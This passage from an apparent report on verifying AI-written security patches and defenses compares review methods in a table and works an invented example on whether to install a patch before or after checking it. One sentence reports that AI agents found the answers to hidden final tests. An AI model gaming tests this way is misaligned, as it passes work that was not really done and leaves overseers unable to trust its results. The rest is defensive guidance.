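| Trial on ordinary logs | False alerts | Missed attacks | No | Tested in part |
| Alert-only or log-only trial | Harm to legitimate users | Excess access that nobody uses | No | Common practice |
| Staged release | Crashes and broken features | Flaws left open | No | Common practice |
| Review by another model | Some mistakes the writer overlooked | Mistakes both models make | Yes | Tested |
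| Expert review | Side effects and weakened controls | Some remaining ways to attack | No | Tested in part |

A check counts as "tested" here if researchers have measured how well it distinguishes good defenses from bad ones, or how much it improves them. The evidence for hiding the final tests comes from individual cases in which agents found the answers. The OpenSSF's advice to require peer review has only partial support, from studies like METR's. No published trials seem to have compared how many break-ins or failures followed when security teams used different combinations of checks.

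### When attackers are already exploiting the flaw

OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the main change from AI as faster attacks, reports and fixes, and calls it manageable with the right practices. But good practices take time, and a two-week review could easily finish after attacks have begun, since most exploitation in Rapid7's latest figures began within a week of disclosure.

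An invented example shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose 80% of AI-written patches close the flaw, and a faulty patch goes unnoticed for 60 days. A two-day check catches three-quarters of the faulty patches, and the team can replace those immediately. The average time for which the flaw stays open is then:

| Choice | Calculation | Days open |
|---|---|---|
| Install without checking | 0.20 × 60 | 12 |
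| Check for two days, then install | 2 + 0.05 × 60 | 5 |
| Install at once and check for two days | 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 | 3.3 |

Checking a patch before installing it is much better than never checking it, because an unchecked faulty patch stays in place for a long time. Installing the patch and then checking it leaves the flaw open for the shortest time. The advantage of installing first is greatest when attacks are already under way. If every attack came in the first two days, a team that installed at once would have an 80% chance of being protected, while a team that checked first would get no protection from the patch.

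The table leaves out patches that break the program or add a new flaw. A hospital might reasonably wait two days if a faulty patch could stop its medical devices, while the owner of a photo-sharing site might accept an hour of broken albums to install the patch sooner. Checking that the patched program builds, blocks the PoC and passes its regression tests often takes minutes. Installing first makes the most sense when the team has at least done those checks and can undo the change quickly.

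A team can also gain time by switching off the vulnerable feature, limiting who can reach it or adding a detection rule. An AI-written rule or access policy needs checking too, but a narrow, temporary restriction is often easier to understand and remove than a change to the program. If a team installs a patch before finishing its checks, it should keep the flaw marked as open. Otherwise the remaining checks may never happen, and the 60 days in the example could become years.
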